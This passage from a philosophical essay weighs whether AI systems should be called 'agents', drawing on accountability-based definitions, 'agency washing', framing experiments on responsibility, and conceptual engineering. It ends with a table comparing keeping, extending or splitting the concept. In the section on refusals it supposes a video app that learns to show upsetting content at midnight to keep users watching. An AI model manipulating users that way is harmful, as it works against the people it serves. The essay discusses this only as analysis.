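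Timaite and Castelle then checked six well-known definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and the ability to compose behaviour. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's definition included anticipating other people's reactions, and it was also the only one with any element of accountability. For Castelfranchi, an agent that has received a favour may be expected to return it.

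Timaite and Castelle conclude that agency means nothing without social accountability. If so, agency isn't a quantity inside a system, and companies that announce "increasingly agentic" models are measuring something that doesn't exist. Timaite and Castelle suggest that anyone who uses an AI agent ask whether they would blame it for a failure, or give it a present and expect one back. A user who finds these questions absurd doesn't really treat the system as an agent.

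This is too strong as an account of what agency is. A spider walking across a table is doing something, even though nobody expects it to answer for it. The account also makes it hard to see how people could be wrong about what is an agent. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children, and if being an agent consisted in being held to account, the pigs would have become agents when the trial opened. Timaite and Castelle could reply that they are describing a social status that a community can confer, like being a licensed driver, but we would still need a word for what the spider is doing.

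This objection does not undermine their practical proposal, which is for regulators to license AI agents for particular activities and combine the licences with insurance. California has already licensed driverless cars, and has sometimes withdrawn the licence. A bank regulator might similarly allow a system to make payments up to a certain amount, as long as a named company is responsible for them. The regulator could do this without a theory of agency, just as governments license lorries without one.

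Their suspicion about motives also still stands. They argue that talk of increasing agency suits companies that may later want to avoid blame, and warn of "agency washing", in which a firm escapes liability for what its AI agents did. The sociologist Monica Casper had made a similar complaint about Latour's followers, whose readiness to attribute agency to non-humans could distract attention from powerful people. Hipólito (2026) makes the criticism most sharply, calling the term "Agentic AI" an "architecture of institutional immunity". On this view, people treat the model as the decision-maker and overlook those who designed, prompted and deployed it.

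Calling a system an "agent" can benefit a company, even one that didn't choose the word for that reason, but only if it reduces the blame the company receives for harm the system causes. In Californian courts it would no longer do so, because AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Outside court, the effect depends on how people react when somebody describes a system as an agent, which psychologists can test.

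### Tool or agent

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500 and told the public that an artificial intelligence had created it. All the money went to Obvious, the Paris collective that had selected and printed the image. Obvious had apparently reused code that Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old, had put online, but Barrat received nothing. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies modeled on the sale.

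In the second study, some participants read a description of the AI as a tool that a human artist used, and others read about an AI artist with humanlike qualities. Those who read about the AI artist held the human artist less responsible, and held both the AI and the technologist who had written its learning algorithm more responsible. They also gave the technologist a larger share of the money or the fine, and the artist a smaller one. Both results held whether the outcome was good or bad.

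This result casts doubt on the theory that the word "agent" lets companies escape responsibility. If people reacted the same way to the bank-account case, calling the system an agent would help the user and hurt the developer. They might not, because the story involved a painting, not a bank robbery, and its technologist was an individual, not a firm with lawyers. But the result suggests that calling a system an agent may shift responsibility from one person to another more than it removes human responsibility.

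In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had 122 American students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In one version of the story, the system was the grammatical subject: it "tried to provide" good advice and "made an error". In the other, the company had designed the system to give advice, and a bad recommendation "was generated".

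On average, the wording made almost no difference. On a scale of 1 to 100, students rated the AI's responsibility at 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version. When Petersen and Almor took account of how much experience the students said they had with AI, they found that only those with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version.

Petersen and Almor also report that the agent version reduced the company's responsibility. This finding would help critics of the word "agent" most, but it came from a statistical model. The simple averages went slightly the other way, with students rating the company's responsibility at 72.1 in the agent version and 69.3 in the instrument version. It would be better to replicate the result before basing a policy on it.

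Neither experiment changed only the word. Epstein and colleagues rewrote the whole description. Only one of Petersen and Almor's versions used the word "error", and both called the system "Dr. A.I.", which is not a neutral name for an instrument. A cleaner test would print the bank-account case twice, with "AI agent" in one copy and "AI program" in the other, and change nothing else. The existing evidence supports the weaker conclusion that the way a story is told can affect whom at least some readers hold responsible.

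### Concepts that nobody can design

Even if better experiments showed that the word misleads people, philosophers might not be able to repair it. Van de Poel argues that conceptual engineering works for some concepts but not others, and that agency is a difficult case.

He calls a concept generic if people use it in many settings or for many purposes, and specific if it has a definite purpose in a definite setting. Control is generic because it comes up in discussions of democracy, responsibility and what makes a life go well. Closed-loop control is specific because engineers use the term for systems that adjust themselves in response to their own results, as a thermostat does. The distinction is one of degree, and democratic control falls in between.

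Van de Poel has four reasons for thinking that nobody can simply redesign a generic concept:

- It has no single well-defined function, so there is nothing definite to judge a new version by.
- It is tied to many other concepts. Anyone who changes "agent" also disturbs "action", "responsibility" and "autonomy".
- Experts don't control what it means, because everybody uses it and much of its meaning is unspoken.
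- It is unclear who would have the right to change it. Van de Poel thinks that even an elected government would be overstepping if it tried.

Van de Poel compares changing a generic concept to changing a country's transport system. An engineer can design a car, but nobody can design the whole system from scratch, because it already exists and too many people shape it. We can only intervene in parts of it and see what happens. In his view, changing such a concept is likewise a matter of social and political intervention rather than design.

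"Agent" is generic by both parts of van de Poel's definition. People use the word for spies, estate agents and cleaning fluids, and even its philosophical sense has at least four uses, from predicting behaviour to recognising rights. Van de Poel lists agency among the generic concepts but treats "artificial agent" as a specific one, which suggests that engineers may define it for their own purposes as long as they don't assume they have defined agency.

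AI researchers have already changed the generic concept of an agent without asking the public. Timaite and Castelle report that historians of AI often trace the technical use of "agent" to a 1958 paper by Oliver Selfridge. It caught on in the 1990s, partly because the World Wide Web was overwhelming people with information and researchers wanted to build software assistants to sort through it. If philosophers leave the concept alone out of respect for the public, that isn't a neutral choice, because its meaning will still drift and the people with products to sell will have the most influence over how it changes. Van de Poel can accept this, since he allows interventions.

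Soltanzadeh offers agency as impact only for use in technology governance, which gives the concept a purpose and a limited group of users, like the concept of brain death. But whereas the Harvard committee left the general concept of death alone, Soltanzadeh keeps the word "agent" and applies it to the doctor as well as the scanner. An inquiry into the Minab strike that adopted his terms would have to use the word in two senses, calling a targeting program an agent in one chapter and asking in the next whether an officer was an agent in the sense that matters to a court.

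Soltanzadeh could avoid this by giving up the word "agent". His six channels hardly depend on it, and a regulator could ask what influenced a decision through design or evaluation without calling each influence an agent. His concept would then be specific in van de Poel's sense. It would also be less exciting, since few people would dispute that a scanner influences a diagnosis.

### "Agentic" and "agential"

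In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) distinguish between agential, agentic and non-agentic systems. An *agential* system is fully autonomous and produces and maintains itself. They think only living organisms currently qualify. An *agentic* system gives the impression of pursuing goals by itself but lacks an organism's independence. They put AI agents built on language models in this category. Tools that don't give even that impression are *non-agentic*.

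Gardner and Baulin want the split because they think describing a machine as an agent misrepresents what happens inside it. A language model multiplies large arrays of numbers, and in their view words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing precise to that description. List would answer that a description of neurons also leaves out beliefs. But Gardner and Baulin also worry that engineers who aim to build an agent may overlook designs that would work better.

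The distinction is reasonable and resembles the self-maintenance test, but the names are much less satisfactory. Few people would hear a difference between "agentic" and "agential" or remember which one applies to bacteria. Other philosophers don't observe the difference either. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* uses "agential" for AI systems that fall somewhere between tools and full agents, which Gardner and Baulin would call "agentic".

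Defining "agentic" by the impression a system gives causes a further problem. A system that looked like an ordinary spreadsheet but quietly moved money between accounts would count as non-agentic, because it would give no impression of agency. The bank would care about what the system could do, regardless of how it looked to users.

### What a refusal might hide

The spreadsheet example is close to the best argument for extending the word to machines. Crook points out that modern AI systems often lack the surface features we use to recognise agents, such as a face or a moving body, yet process information well enough to undermine what we want. This is most dangerous when a system works against its users. Suppose a video app learns that you stay longer when it shows you something upsetting at midnight. You would be on your guard against a person who treated you like that, but if you think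 of the app as a tool, you may assume that it does only what you direct it to do.

Calling a machine an "agent" is a useful warning here, because we expect agents to find ways around obstacles. Besides checking that it works, as they would with a tool, people who take on an agent ask what it might do if the instructions are vague. The user in the bank-account case would have benefited from asking this.

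According to Facal, participants at the symposium disagreed about whether this kind of language helps. Some thought it conveys the dangers of advanced AI, and others thought it distracts from nearer problems, such as how institutions deploy these systems and how people come to depend on them. Each view could be right for a different audience. For example, a security engineer who hears "agent" may think of restricting the system's permissions, while a lonely teenager may think of the system as a friend.

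We can also take a thing's influence seriously without calling it an agent. Some philosophers want to call certain artefacts moral agents to account for their role in moral life. Brey (2014) responds with what he calls structural ethics, which studies that role but reserves moral agency for beings that can know right from wrong. Similarly, health inspectors treated asbestos as a serious hazard without considering it an agent. Unlike asbestos, however, an AI system can try another approach when its first one fails, and this behaviour is why some people want a stronger word than "influence".

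Refusing to call machines agents can also harm people. Alexis Morin-Martel, another speaker at the symposium, fears a growing "agentic distrust". As chatbots become harder to tell from people, we may suspect that whoever is writing to us isn't a genuine agent, and stop offering the explanations and apologies that we owe one another. For example, a man may shout at a woman in a call centre because he thinks she is a chatbot. Redefining "agent" wouldn't help her much, but requiring chatbots to identify themselves might.

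### How the options compare

The table shows how the four options do on the earlier tests for a good concept. In it, "extend" means using one broad concept of an agent for both people and machines.

| Test | Keep | Extend | Split | New word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | People may expect a passive tool | Warns of persistence, but suggests human scruples | Good if each term names an ability | Poor until people learn what it means |
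| Deeds and events | Clear for people, disputed for the break-in | Too broad if any impact counts | The system can act in one sense and not in another | Needs its own account of what the system did |
| Answering | Directs attention to people, but may hide what the system did | May shift blame to the system or between people | Good if nobody infers blame from the weaker term | Much the same as splitting |
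| Rights | Could overlook a machine that had interests | Could suggest rights where there are none | Keeps the matter separate | Keeps the matter separate |
| Familiar cases | Unchanged | Dice and scanners may join us | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Durability | Depends on an unsettled dispute about machine beliefs | Good | Good if the terms describe abilities | May date with the technology |

Extending the word "agent" to machines is the worst option, mainly because people would then draw too many different conclusions from one word. Calling a system an agent does help people predict what it will do, but narrower wording could give the same warning. A company could tell its customers that a system "pursues goals and may choose its own methods", which is more informative than calling it an agent and doesn't suggest that it would be ashamed of doing something wrong.

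Keeping the old concept of an agent is better than its critics allow. It preserves the distinction between doing something, like waving, and having something happen to you, like being tickled, and it gives nobody an excuse to avoid responsibility. But it works only if people who say an AI system isn't an agent still describe what the system did. It also leaves open whether machines are agents until philosophers agree on what it takes to have beliefs. Sebo makes a fair objection to excluding machines because their goals came from outside, since our own goals came from biology and upbringing.

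A new word would work nearly as well as a split if people adopted it, but Fossa is probably right that they won't, because "AI agent" is short and products are already sold under that name.

The remaining option is to split the concept, which fits van de Poel's view that experts can design specific concepts and leave the general one alone. A safety standard could define "AI agent" by what a system can do, a statute could set out who pays when one causes harm, and philosophers could go on arguing about agency. The weakness of this option is that people drop qualifiers. "Mobile phone" became "phone", and a child who hears "phone" now doesn't think of a landline. People are already shortening "AI agent" to "agent", so whoever writes the standard or the statute will have to restore the qualifier wherever it matters.
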